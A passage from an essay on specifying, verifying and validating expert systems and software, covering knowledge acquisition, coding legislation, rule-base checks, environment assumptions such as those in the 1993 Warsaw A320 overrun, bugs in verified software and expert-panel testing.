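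Open texture differs from tacit knowledge because the expert may have nothing to state. The park keeper has no view about the memorial, even a tacit one, so a complete record of what he knows would not contain an answer, and somebody will have to decide. In the notation of Knauf and colleagues, the target behaviour R may not yet contain a pair for this input.

The council can decide in advance by defining a vehicle as any object with wheels and an engine. This definition is exact enough for a program, but it would ban both the memorial and an ambulance on its way to an injured child. So people can write a rule that gives an answer in every case despite open texture, but they cannot guarantee, from the present meaning of our words, that the answer will be acceptable in cases nobody has considered.

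### Reasons made for the occasion

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition*, questioned whether experts have stored rules to report. They proposed the "insight hypothesis" as a better foundation for tools that collect knowledge. Their view belongs to situated cognition, a school of thought that stresses how much thinking depends on the situation. Compton (2013), in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, summarises the idea as it applies to expert systems: experts never describe how they reach a conclusion, but instead give a justification created for the particular context.

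Suppose a sommelier recommends a young, tannic red with grilled pork. She tells a diner who wanted a white that the smoky taste would overwhelm it, and a diner who wanted a light, fruity red that the fat in the meat needs tannin. Each explanation suits the diner who hears it. But if a knowledge engineer writes down "smoky food needs red wine", the sommelier will reject that rule as soon as someone orders smoked salmon. She never held the rule, so she had not forgotten to mention an exception to it.

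If this account is right, no interview can recover the rule behind the sommelier's recommendation, but a rule she never used could still reproduce what she recommends. The builders of MYCIN and R1 wanted programs that performed well and had little interest in modelling how doctors or engineers think. Slatter, in *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, concluded that designing expert systems inherently involves a significant degree of imitating human thinking, but that trying to imitate it indiscriminately is unrealistic. Compton and Jansen's argument thus shows that turning explanations directly into rules is unreliable, which makes a good specification harder to write but not impossible.

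*Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* reports a stronger conclusion from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that human knowledge depends on context in a way that makes it fundamentally impossible to reproduce. The sommelier's case doesn't establish this. If her choice depends on the weather or the mood of the table, an engineer can add both to the program's inputs. Dreyfus would need to show that this process never ends, so he would have to rely on something like the qualification problem.

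### The bottleneck as a practical problem

Most knowledge engineers treated these difficulties as practical ones. Edward Feigenbaum, who led early work on expert systems at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck, a kind of problem that better tools can ease. *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) likewise describes the central problem as the demand that development and maintenance place on experts and engineers. According to Compton, participants in the knowledge acquisition workshops debated situated cognition intensely in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but the discussion soon faded and most of them returned to engineering.

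They had good reason to think they could improve on the usual interviews. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of knowledge acquisition methods, argued that builders often overvalued textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems. It found some value in every method and recommended choosing one to suit the field, the task, the expert and the engineer.

One technique, based on the work of the psychologist George Kelly, asks experts for comparisons instead of rules. The interviewer has the expert choose three objects from the field and say how two are alike and differ from the third. A sommelier might say that only two of three wines would hold up against a spicy sauce, revealing a distinction the interviewer had not known to ask about. *Beyond the Repertory Grid* objects that designers of knowledge-acquisition tools gave little attention to helping people form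 their concepts in the first place.

The tools that Birmingham and Klinker review start from a known method of solving the problem. Suppose the method is to propose a design, check it against constraints and revise it if it breaks one. The tool can then prompt the expert to name each constraint and say what to change when a design violates it. These questions are much easier to answer than "How do you design things?", but they will miss any knowledge that doesn't fit the method.

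Compton himself maintained one of the first medical expert systems in routine clinical use. Over four years its knowledge base doubled in size and its accuracy rose from 96 to 99.7 per cent, which cut errors from 40 per thousand cases to 3. This is some evidence for the engineers' view, because persistent correction removed most of the mistakes. But the team had to add as much knowledge as the system had started with to gain less than four percentage points. The figures also cover only the cases the system handled, and don't show whether further work would have removed the remaining errors.

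Better questions can draw out knowledge that people merely neglected to mention, and repeated correction can supply many of the missing exceptions. Neither method will produce the right answer about the truck on the pedestal, because nobody knows it yet.

### When several people formalise the same law

Once knowledge is in words, someone must still turn the words into a formal language. Legislation allows a test of this step on its own, because the drafters have already written down the rules. The Rules as Code movement aims to produce versions of laws that computers can run. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that people used to see this largely as literal translation, with the code mirroring the text, and that researchers are now turning to approaches that treat it as interpretation.

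Two small experiments measured how closely independent coders agree. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports the later experiment and describes the earlier one as the first of its kind. In the earlier experiment, three legally trained research assistants translated sections of Australia's Copyright Act into a formal logic. They wrote "atoms", simple statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a literary work", and combined them into if-then rules. The logic allowed one rule to override another, so a general ban on copying could coexist with an exception for research, much as McCarthy's rule about boats can coexist with a rule about leaks.

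In the first week, the three coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including those for research and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on the main atoms, then worked alone again on three different sections. To measure similarity, the researchers divided the number of atoms two coders shared by the average number the two had written, and did the same for rules.

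For the later experiment, researchers trained eight law students in Dhaka to build atoms from the grammar of a sentence by picking out its subject, predicate, object and so on. The students worked in two groups of four. They first encoded the three sections from the earlier study's second week while the research team monitored them, then encoded the four exceptions and one more section without monitoring.

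Both research teams calculated similarity twice, first on the encodings as the coders had written them. For the second calculation, the earlier team cleaned up differences in naming, tense and structure, while the later team matched by hand any atoms and rules that had the same meaning.

| Coders and conditions | Atoms, as written | Atoms, after cleaning or matching | Rules, as written | Rules, after cleaning or matching |
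|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on atoms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Two groups, without monitoring | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Two groups, with monitoring | 88.9% | 97.53% | 86.7% | 97.33% |

The zero in the first row exaggerates the disagreement because the measure compares how people wrote their rules and ignores what the rules imply. "If A or B, then C" is equivalent to the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but a coder who wrote the single rule and one who wrote the pair would share no rules. Coders differed in a similar way over a right that applies to literary works "other than a computer program". One put a "not" into a single rule, and another wrote three rules, including an exception. A more informative test would run the different encodings on the same disputes and count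 how often they reached different conclusions. The Australian researchers did only preliminary testing of this kind, on a few court cases.

Other differences affected the content. The Act lists matters to which regard "shall" be had in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair, but one of the three coders did not record that considering them is obligatory. Mistakes in encoding the law can do great harm. Legal errors in Australia's automated "robodebt" system led the government to pursue hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion dollars.

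The coders also found open texture in phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work". They turned these phrases into atoms and marked many with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. A program can apply the resulting rule, which states exactly what follows if the acknowledgment is sufficient, but a judge must still decide what counts as sufficient.

The improvement with meetings and monitoring is harder to interpret. Each experiment used different sections of the Act for its two conditions, so the sections in one condition may have been easier to encode. Three coders and two groups are also very small samples. The monitored groups may have agreed because they had learned the research team's way of reading the Act, and that reading could be wrong. The experiments do support the conclusion that people who begin with the same written rules and work alone will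 often produce different formal versions, and that at least some of the differences matter. Even if experts could say everything they know, the specification could still depend on who wrote it.

### Having the machine write it down

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest having AI systems do much of the writing. They argue that language models learn a great deal of implicit knowledge, such as habits of reasoning and rules of thumb, that people never documented and cannot check. They want the systems to put this knowledge into "Knowledge Objects", structured records that each contain a claim or procedure, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and who has checked it. The system would draft the records from its work with people, for instance in code reviews, and experts would confirm, correct or reject them.

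In the proposal's illustration, a record contains a warning that a common way of sharing a database connection causes faults in busy web services. An engineer called Alice reviews the evidence and endorses the record. Six weeks later, her colleague Bob finds a kind of database to which the warning does not apply and adds this to the record's limitations. Bob's discovery is a small example of the qualification problem. The proposal deals with it sensibly by letting people record exceptions as they find them, but the record was incomplete when Alice endorsed it and may still be incomplete after Bob's addition.

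The proposal assumes that implicit knowledge can be stated. Liu and colleagues define it as knowledge that people have not extracted because the effort exceeds the perceived benefit, and they cite Polanyi for this. But Polanyi wrote about what people cannot tell, and the definition fits Collins's relational knowledge much better. The assumption is plausible for a programmer's unrecorded debugging steps, which a machine could easily write up, but less so for the cyclist's sense of what other road users will tolerate.

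A second assumption is that the record describes what the system relies on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models' explanations often do not reflect how the models reached their answers, and Compton and Jansen thought the same of human experts. Alice can confirm that the warning about databases is true, but her endorsement does not show that the system used it when advising Bob or will follow it next time.

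The proposal also relies heavily on the people who check the records. Liu and colleagues write that because these people took part in the work that produced the records, "they hold the ground truth" needed to assess them. This assumes that the first gap is closed, at least for the matter at hand. Alice may have seen a dozen failures and still be mistaken about their cause. Liu and colleagues respond to the concern that checking will be too slow by noting that one senior engineer's review can serve 99 other developers, but a mistaken endorsement would also reach those developers.

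They report no experiment, but propose pilot projects in a single field as a first test of whether checked records reduce errors more than unchecked ones do. These projects will need a way to count errors that does not depend on the people who endorsed the records.

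## What a proof of correctness takes for granted

Once a specification exists, a verifier can compare a system with it, no matter who wrote the specification. Verifiers of expert systems often had little more than the systems' rules, so they searched the rules for anomalies such as contradictions.

### Rules that agree with one another

In 1982 Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe described a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised on chemotherapy. It grouped the rules that determined the same thing, such as the dose of a drug, and made a table of every combination of conditions those rules could distinguish. The table showed where rules conflicted or duplicated one another, and which combinations no rule covered. A person had to decide whether any real patient could fit the uncovered combinations. Later tools, including those of Alun Preece and his colleagues,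 also looked for circular chains of rules.

A rule base can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. These four rules advise people whether to skate on a frozen pond:

- k1: ice = weak ← (thickness = thick)
- k2: ice = strong ← (thickness = thin)
- k3: advice = skate ← (ice = strong)
- k4: advice = stay off ← (ice = weak)

No two rules share a condition, so none can contradict or repeat another. The reasoning goes from thickness to ice to advice, with no loops. Both thicknesses lead to some advice, and both pieces of advice can occur. The program passes every check, even though its advice for thin ice is to skate.

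The writer has mixed up "thick" and "thin". Swapping them would correct the rules, but the checks would give the same results, because they depend only on which symbols match.

Suppose someone who understands ice adds a fifth rule, k5: advice = skate ← (thickness = thick). For thick ice, k5 gives the advice to skate, while k1 and k4 together give the advice to stay off. Early checkers compared rules two at a time and would have missed this contradiction, since k4 and k5 have different conditions. A checker that follows chains of rules finds it, but can't determine whether k5 or one of the older rules is wrong. Adding k5 helps only because its author did not share the first writer's mistake.

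### What a specification adds

Meseguer and Preece, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, compare checking rules for consistency with checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large or too small for the computer to store. That check is useful, but a program that passes it may still calculate the wrong thing. They want verifiers to also check properties that come from the subject itself. For example, a program that diagnoses illness must not ignore a cause that could kill the patient, even an unlikely one, and a program that prescribes drugs must never recommend a dangerous dose.

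The corresponding property for the pond is that the program never outputs "skate" when the ice is thin. A checker given this property immediately finds the fault in the first four rules. But somebody has to supply the property, and the person who wrote k1 and k2 might have got it backwards too.

Meseguer and Preece recommended writing specifications at two levels. A "black box" specification states which outputs are correct for each input, and a "glass box" specification describes how the system should arrive at them. Verifiers can compare the two before anyone has written a program, when mistakes are easier to fix, and can later compare individual parts of the program with the glass box. Some specification languages are executable, so a computer can run the specification to produce the required output for any test case, and testers don't have to ask an expert about each one.

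They also claimed that formal specifications eliminate the trouble caused by ambiguous requirements. This is true of the checks that come after the specification, but the requirements people gave the specification's writer were still ambiguous, and the writer had to choose an interpretation. Meseguer and Preece say one can consider this problem separately from verification. It is the second gap, and their method does little to close it.

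They admitted that they knew of no practical experience with formal specifications in the verification and validation of knowledge-based systems. Few of the specialised languages had well-developed methods of proof, and the general-purpose languages took a great deal of work to use. For complicated systems they suggested "mini-models", each of which specifies one aspect of the system and leaves the rest open. This looks like their most practical idea, because a doctor may be certain that a dose is dangerous without being certain which dose is best.

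### Assumptions about the world

A program proof starts from a mathematical description of what each instruction does and shows that every possible run of the program satisfies the specification. This is a much stronger result than any number of successful tests. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. It adds that software that must run continuously with very few failures would need an impractical amount of testing to show that it is reliable.

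But people usually want a program to bring about something outside the computer. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on requirements at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described what else has to be true for that to happen. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. They call the computer and its software "the machine", and everything relevant outside it "the environment". A requirement is a relationship that the customer wants in the environment, and a specification describes how the machine behaves where it meets the environment. The argument for the whole system has this form, in which ⇒ means "implies":

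environment assumptions ∧ specification ⇒ requirement

The zoo requires that nobody enters without paying. Let c be the number of coins inserted so far, p the number of times visitors have pushed the barrier, and e the number of visitors who have entered. The requirement is that e ≤ c at all times. The machine receives a signal for every coin and every push, and can lock or unlock the barrier, but it gets no signal when someone enters. It can't make anyone insert a coin, either. So "keep e ≤ c" is no use to a programmer as it stands, and the developers have to derive something the machine can do. Slightly simplified, the derivation goes like this:

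1. Environment assumption: pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. So e ≤ p.
2. Environment assumption: nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.
3. Specification: the machine keeps the barrier locked whenever p = c.
4. From 2 and 3, a push can happen only when p < c. So p never exceeds c.
5. From 1 and 4, e ≤ p ≤ c, which gives the requirement.

The programmer has to satisfy only line 3, and a program proof can show that the software does so. Lines 1 and 2 are about the physical turnstile and the people who use it, and Jackson and Zave assume no more about these than they need. They rely on the lock only if the machine alternates its "unlock" and "lock" signals, because otherwise the turnstile might jam or ignore them. A real turnstile also needs time to lock after the last paid push, so the designers must either assume that the next visitor can't push before it locks or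 revise the specification.

If a child crawls under the barrier, line 1 is false and e may exceed c. The program still meets its specification, and a record of the machine's signals would show no error, because the machine never receives a signal for an entry. The proof that lines 1 to 3 imply the requirement is still valid, but it doesn't apply on a day when line 1 is false.

Zave sums up the approach by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing". It does not guarantee that the customer has asked for the right thing (a zoo might regret charging small children, for example), but it states each assumption where someone can read it and object. Jackson and Zave point out that observing two pushes in a row, for instance, could show their assumption about pushes and entries to be false.

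Another device in the environment can make an assumption false. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, discusses a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speed rises. The design relies on the assumption that rising engine speed means the driver wants to move off. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that follows its specification could release the brake while the car is stopped on a hill. Van Lamsweerde therefore separates physical laws from assumptions that may not always hold, including expectations about what drivers will do, and notes that assumptions tend to change as the environment changes.

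### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. A passenger and one of the pilots died. The Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, describes three ways of slowing the aircraft after landing. Ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings, destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and brakes slow the wheels.

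Reverse thrust in flight could be catastrophic, and spoilers are dangerous too if they extend when the wings still need lift. The aircraft therefore needed some way of detecting that it had landed. Each main landing gear, one under each wing, has a shock absorber that compresses under a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. If the pilot had selected the devices, they operated under these conditions, where ∨ means "or":

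- spoilers ← (both shock absorbers compressed) ∨ (wheels on both main gears turning at more than 72 knots)
- reversers ← (both shock absorbers compressed)
- wheel brakes ← (wheels on both main gears turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates)

The accident report describes the wheel brakes inconsistently, since elsewhere it makes them depend on the 72-knot figure. In both versions, the brakes work only if the wheels are turning fast enough.

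A weather front was crossing the airport as the aircraft approached. Pilots who had landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower's reports had led them to expect a different wind, but they had a strong tailwind, which further increased their speed over the ground. The pilot banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched the runway first.

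| Time (UTC) | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main gear touches down at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Reverser levers are at full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main gear touches down |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers are fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
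| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact, found they weren't working and asked his colleague for help. According to the investigators, the bounce of the right gear had misled the crew into thinking both main gears were down. The crew could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers. In the nine seconds before the left gear touched down, the aircraft used 755 metres of runway.

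The bank explains only part of the delay. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that when the nose gear touched down at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's about 59 tonnes. That left just over 9 tonnes on the wheels, while compressing both shock absorbers would have taken at least 12.6. So the condition would have failed at that moment even with the wings level, and Leyman thought braking would still have started about four seconds late.

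Wheel speed could also have met the condition for deploying the spoilers. But the runway was wet, three of the four main tyres were worn, and little weight was pressing the tyres down. In those conditions tyres can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without gripping the surface. The investigators were sure of aquaplaning only on the final stretch of runway. Leyman argued that it happened throughout the landing roll and kept the wheels from spinning up after touchdown. If he is right, the two tests for spoilers were much less independent than they look, because the excess lift helped prevent both from being met.

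In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the requirement was that the braking devices should be available on the runway and not in the air. The specification used signals from the shock absorbers and wheels. To link the two, the designers needed an environment assumption, roughly that an aircraft on the runway will very soon have both shock absorbers compressed or its wheels turning fast. At Warsaw this assumption was false for nine seconds. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, a textbook chapter, states that the inquiry showed the braking software had operated according to its specification. The recorded sequence fits that description, since the spoilers and reversers began to move soon after the left gear touched down. A proof that the software met its specification would have been correct, but it would not have shortened the landing.

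In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the flight manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation and found ambiguities and omissions. He recommended giving every condition in the environment two names, one for the condition itself and one for the value the system senses. The manual's phrase "at main landing gear touchdown" covers both. With separate names, "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown", an engineer has to write down why the second should follow from the first, and a colleague who knows how pilots land in a crosswind can challenge that reasoning.

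This assumption only partly explains the accident. The accident report gives the crew's decisions as the cause, and says that the aircraft's design and insufficient information in its operations manual also affected their actions. Leyman calculated that the aircraft could have stopped in 2,745 metres, just short of the runway's end, if the right main gear and nose gear had been enough to start the braking. It would also have stopped in about 2,350 metres without aquaplaning, and in 2,225 metres if the crew had kept within Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind. He concluded that there was no point in trying to isolate a single cause.

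There was also more than one way to repair the argument. According to a University of Bielefeld page on the accident, Peter Mellor pointed out that engineers could have modified the software or reduced the load at which the landing gear switch closes. Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa recommended using less than full flap in extreme weather, which would reduce the lift on the runway. Unlike modifying the software, changing how pilots fly makes the assumption more likely to be true without changing the specification.

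Such an assumption can become less reliable even if nobody changes the software. Leyman found that the braking logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8 knots for gusts, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which reduced the margin to 3.

### Models, machines and proofs

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had made a general argument of this kind in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). One of his examples was an American missile-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, which reported a massive Soviet attack in October 1960. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

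Smith explained that designers always start by choosing a model, a simplified picture of the world that contains some objects and properties and leaves out the rest. The specification and the program both depend on this model, and a proof compares one with the other. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification, and the program can still match the specification perfectly. But the system acts in the actual world, which includes everything the model left out. Smith thought that even better designers would have to simplify, since nobody can reason about everything at once. He wanted computer scientists to call what these proofs establish "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

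Smith's argument holds for proof, but people can also compare a model with the world in other ways. Engineers could have discovered that the model left out the moon by running the radar for a month without acting on its warnings, and could then have added it. Such a test gives evidence rather than proof, and it does not reveal the next omission. Smith himself thought verification had its uses.

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer published *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which concerned the computer rather than the world around it. Fetzer distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program running on a physical machine, which causes physical events. A mathematician can prove what an algorithm does. She can also prove what a program does on an abstract machine, which by definition behaves as its axioms say. But only observation can show whether a physical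 chip behaves that way. Fetzer concluded that proof could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform.

The article infuriated many computer scientists, and ten of them complained in a letter to the journal that it distorted the practice and goals of verification. Their main objection was that nobody competent had promised a guarantee about physical hardware. Verifiers prove statements about mathematical models of programs and machines. Engineers likewise use mathematical models to design bridges, and their calculations are considered useful even though steel can have hidden flaws. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic to the article. They replied that specialists might understand the limits of verification, but the public, hearing that a system had been "verified", did not.

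Some verifiers said much the same as Fetzer about their own work. Avra Cohn, who worked on proofs about a British microprocessor called Viper, wrote in 1989 that a proof can be about models of a physical device and of its designers' intentions, but not about the device or the intentions themselves. A verifier can remove many possible sources of error by extending the proof from the program down to the compiler, and from there to a model of the processor's circuits, but someone still has to compare that model with an actual chip.

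Fetzer's conclusion therefore seems right but less damaging than he made it sound. Processors occasionally fail to behave as described, but programmers make mistakes far more often, and a proof can eliminate a large class of those. Smith's point matters more in practice, because engineers design a chip to match its model but have no such control over the moon or the weather at Warsaw.

### Bugs in verified software

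These arguments suggest that verified software should have few faults in the part the proof covers, and that the remaining faults should occur mostly where the proof relies on assumptions about unproved parts. Researchers have since looked for these faults.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, for which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had written a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves as the source program requires.

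Some of CompCert's bugs were in the part that first reads the source program, which the proof did not then cover. Others came from its model of the processor. Certain PowerPC instructions have room for only a 16-bit number, but the model left out this limit. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers too large to fit, and the proof did not rule them out because they were legal in the model. In this case the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.

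But the researchers found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, where compilers rearrange programs to make them faster, and where every other compiler they tested had bugs. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested that had not produced wrong code, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proof prevented mistakes that skilled programmers otherwise make. However, a compiler is a favourable case for verification, because its users largely agree on the specification.

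Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined a harder kind of software in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement even when messages get lost and machines crash. The researchers studied three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had proved important parts correct. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

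None of the 16 bugs was in the verified implementation of the protocols, the procedures that keep the computers in agreement. This is impressive, because such protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong. Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's proof, for instance, relied on the network delivering each message exactly once, but the developers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. When a message arrived twice, the system could break the guarantee that had been proved. As with the child under the turnstile, an assumption about the environment was false, but here the developers had some control over the environment and could have made the assumption true.

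Two more bugs were in the tools that check proofs, and three were in specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each client's request only once, so a program that carried out a request twice would have passed verification.

The counts cover only the bugs that the researchers found in three research prototypes, so they cannot show how often verified software fails or how that compares with ordinary software of the same kind. They do indicate where testers of verified software should look. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools aimed at the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

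## Testing a system against a panel of experts

The procedure that Knauf and colleagues offered for bridging the second gap is a blind marking exercise with six steps:

1. A program generates test cases from the system's rules.
2. Each expert answers every case, and so does the system. An expert may answer "unknown".
3. A program removes the names and shuffles the answers to each case.
4. Each expert marks every answer, including their own, as correct (1) or incorrect (0), and says whether they are sure of the mark (1) or unsure (0). They may also decline to mark an answer.
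5. A program combines the marks into a "validity" between 0 and 1 for each case, and averages these figures for the whole system.
6. Another procedure repairs the rules that produced badly marked answers.

The marking is anonymous because experts differ in competence, in how they see themselves and in their bias for or against automation (Knauf, Gonzalez and Jantke, *Validating Rule-Based Systems*, 1999). A sommelier who dislikes computers can't mark down the computer's choice of wine if she doesn't know which one it is, but she may well remember her own choice.

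### Why they called it a Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that an examiner converse with a hidden partner. If the examiner took a computer for a human being, that would be a reason to call the computer intelligent. Jantke and colleagues rejected this conclusion. They agreed with the writer Halpern, who called the test "not an experiment but a trap", that it shows only whether a program can fool people. However, they kept the idea of questioning a hidden candidate.

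In their version, nobody has to guess which answers came from the machine. A system could get full marks for choosing wines that no sommelier would have thought of, provided the experts approve of them on reflection, while a system indistinguishable from a mediocre sommelier could fail. The name is a little misleading because the method tests whether experts accept the answers, not whether the system resembles an expert in any other way.

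### Weighting the marks

Let p be an expert's estimated competence on a case, c the expert's certainty about the system's answer, and r the mark for that answer. The system's validity on the case is a weighted mean of the marks, where Σ means "add up over all the experts":

validity = Σ(p × c × r) / Σ(p × c)

Suppose three experts mark one of the system's answers as follows:

| Expert | Competence (p) | Certainty (c) | Mark (r) | p × c × r | p × c |
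|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The validity is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. Two of the three experts approved of the answer, but the third was unsure, so her mark has no effect. If she had been sure, the validity would have been 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. If none of them had been sure, the formula would have given 0 / 0, which is undefined.

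The competence figures are also estimates, which the program makes afresh for each expert on each case. A sommelier may be excellent on fish and poor on game, so this is more sensible than one figure for each person. Jantke and colleagues use five sources:

- Self-assessment (one sixth of the total). Half of this depends on whether the expert gave an answer instead of "unknown", and half on the share of other people's answers that the expert was willing to mark.
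- Certainty (one sixth). This is the share of other people's answers that the expert marked with certainty.
- Consistency (one sixth). The expert earns this by marking their own answer as correct.
- Stability (one sixth). The expert earns this by being sure of the mark they gave their own answer.
- Colleagues' marks (one third). Among the colleagues who were sure about the expert's answer, this is the share who marked it correct.

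In the first two items, "other people's answers" include the system's.

Jantke and colleagues put the sources into three groups (the first two, the next two, and the marks from an expert's colleagues) and weighted the groups equally because they found no reason to prefer one. But this gives two thirds of the weight to an expert's confidence and consistency. An expert who is sure of everything and stands by her own answer has a competence of at least 2/3, even if all her colleagues are sure that the answer is wrong. An expert who marks everyone's answers but is unsure of every mark also has a competence of 2/3 if he and all his colleagues mark his own answer correct. Her marks count in full towards the system's validity, but his don't count because he is unsure of them.

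### What the panel catches and what it misses

In the invented domain with inputs a to e, for example, both experts know that e calls for y, but the system answers x. They mark x wrong, so its validity is 0, and the method has found an error in the second gap.

At c, where y is right, expert 1 and the system answer x, while expert 2 answers y. If each expert is sure and rejects the other's answer, each has a competence of 2/3 and the system scores exactly 0.5. At a, the experts also give different answers, but both are right. Marking helps here because expert 1 may accept y as equally good, which would distinguish this harmless difference from the conflict at c.

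Now suppose that expert 2 shares the mistake about c. Both experts and the system answer x, and both experts are sure that x is correct. Because the experts agree about everything, each has a competence of 1, the highest possible, and the system's validity is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 1. The system gets full marks for a wrong answer, and the experts had no chance to consider y because nobody proposed it.

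If the system had answered y, it would have been right, but the experts would have scored it 0. The repair procedure would then have replaced a correct rule with a wrong one.

The average over all cases can also hide serious errors. A system that gives perfect answers in 95 cases and fatal ones in five has an average validity of 0.95. Under this method, a system counts as valid if its average reaches a threshold chosen for the field. Jantke and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the important cases before averaging.

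### Repairing the "guilty" rules

The repair procedure checks the rules that lead directly to a final answer. For each rule, it averages the system's validity over the cases in which the rule was used. It also calculates the validity of every other answer that anyone gave to those cases. If any of these answers has a higher validity than the rule's average, the procedure labels the rule "guilty".

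Suppose the test includes several fowl dinners, and the panel accepts the wine program's fruity red with all of them except Asian-style boiled fowl, for which everyone prefers a white. Rule r1, which recommends the red for all fowl, is then guilty. The procedure groups the cases by their best-marked answers and builds a new rule for each group from the input values its cases share. In this example, it can add a rule recommending the white for Asian-style boiled fowl, the exception missing from the original specification.

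If one other answer is best in every case that used the rule, the procedure changes the rule's conclusion to that answer. The repairs can be odd because the procedure always treats the last rule in the chain as the faulty one. For example, the skating program infers that thin ice is strong because its writer confused "thick" and "thin". The last rule, k3, reasonably recommends skating if the ice is strong. But the experts reject "skate" for thin ice, so the procedure changes k3 to say that people should stay off strong ice. For the same reason, it changes k4 to recommend skating on weak ice.

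The advice is now right for both thicknesses because two mistakes cancel out. The experts would rate the repaired program as fully correct, since they see only its advice, not its intermediate conclusions. But if someone later adds a rule allowing cars onto strong ice, the program will allow them onto thin ice.

### Thirty-six errors in a program about birds

The panel can mark only the cases it sees, so much depends on the first step, generating those cases. For example, the Ornithologist, a program that a master's student wrote for bird-watchers, has a rule that an American black duck must be more than 17 and less than 24 inches long. Within those limits, the exact length makes no difference to the rule, so the test generator needs only the values 17 and 24 and others just above and below them. If a conclusion doesn't depend on some input, the generator gives that input a default value.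 It then removes cases that other cases already cover.

The result is a "quasi-exhaustive" set of cases, which should reveal every error that testing all possible cases would. For large systems even this set may be too big, so Knauf and colleagues also describe a way to keep only the more important cases, judged by criteria such as how critical the output is.

The generator uses the rules under test to determine which factors matter. If none of the wine program's rules for the fruity red mentions preparation or style, the generator fills in the defaults, perhaps "grilled" and "Western", when it makes cases for that wine, so the panel may never see the boiled Asian fowl case. The rule's author did not realise that preparation mattered, and the test can easily miss this too.

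Michels, Abel and colleagues (1998), in *Investigating the Validity of a Test Case Selection Methodology*, tried the generator on the Ornithologist, a program with 71 rules that identified 65 kinds of bird from up to 14 inputs. With length measured in tenths of an inch, there were 35,108,736,000 possible combinations of inputs. The generator produced 317 "positive" cases, in which the program identifies a bird, and 1,063 "negative" cases, in which it does not.

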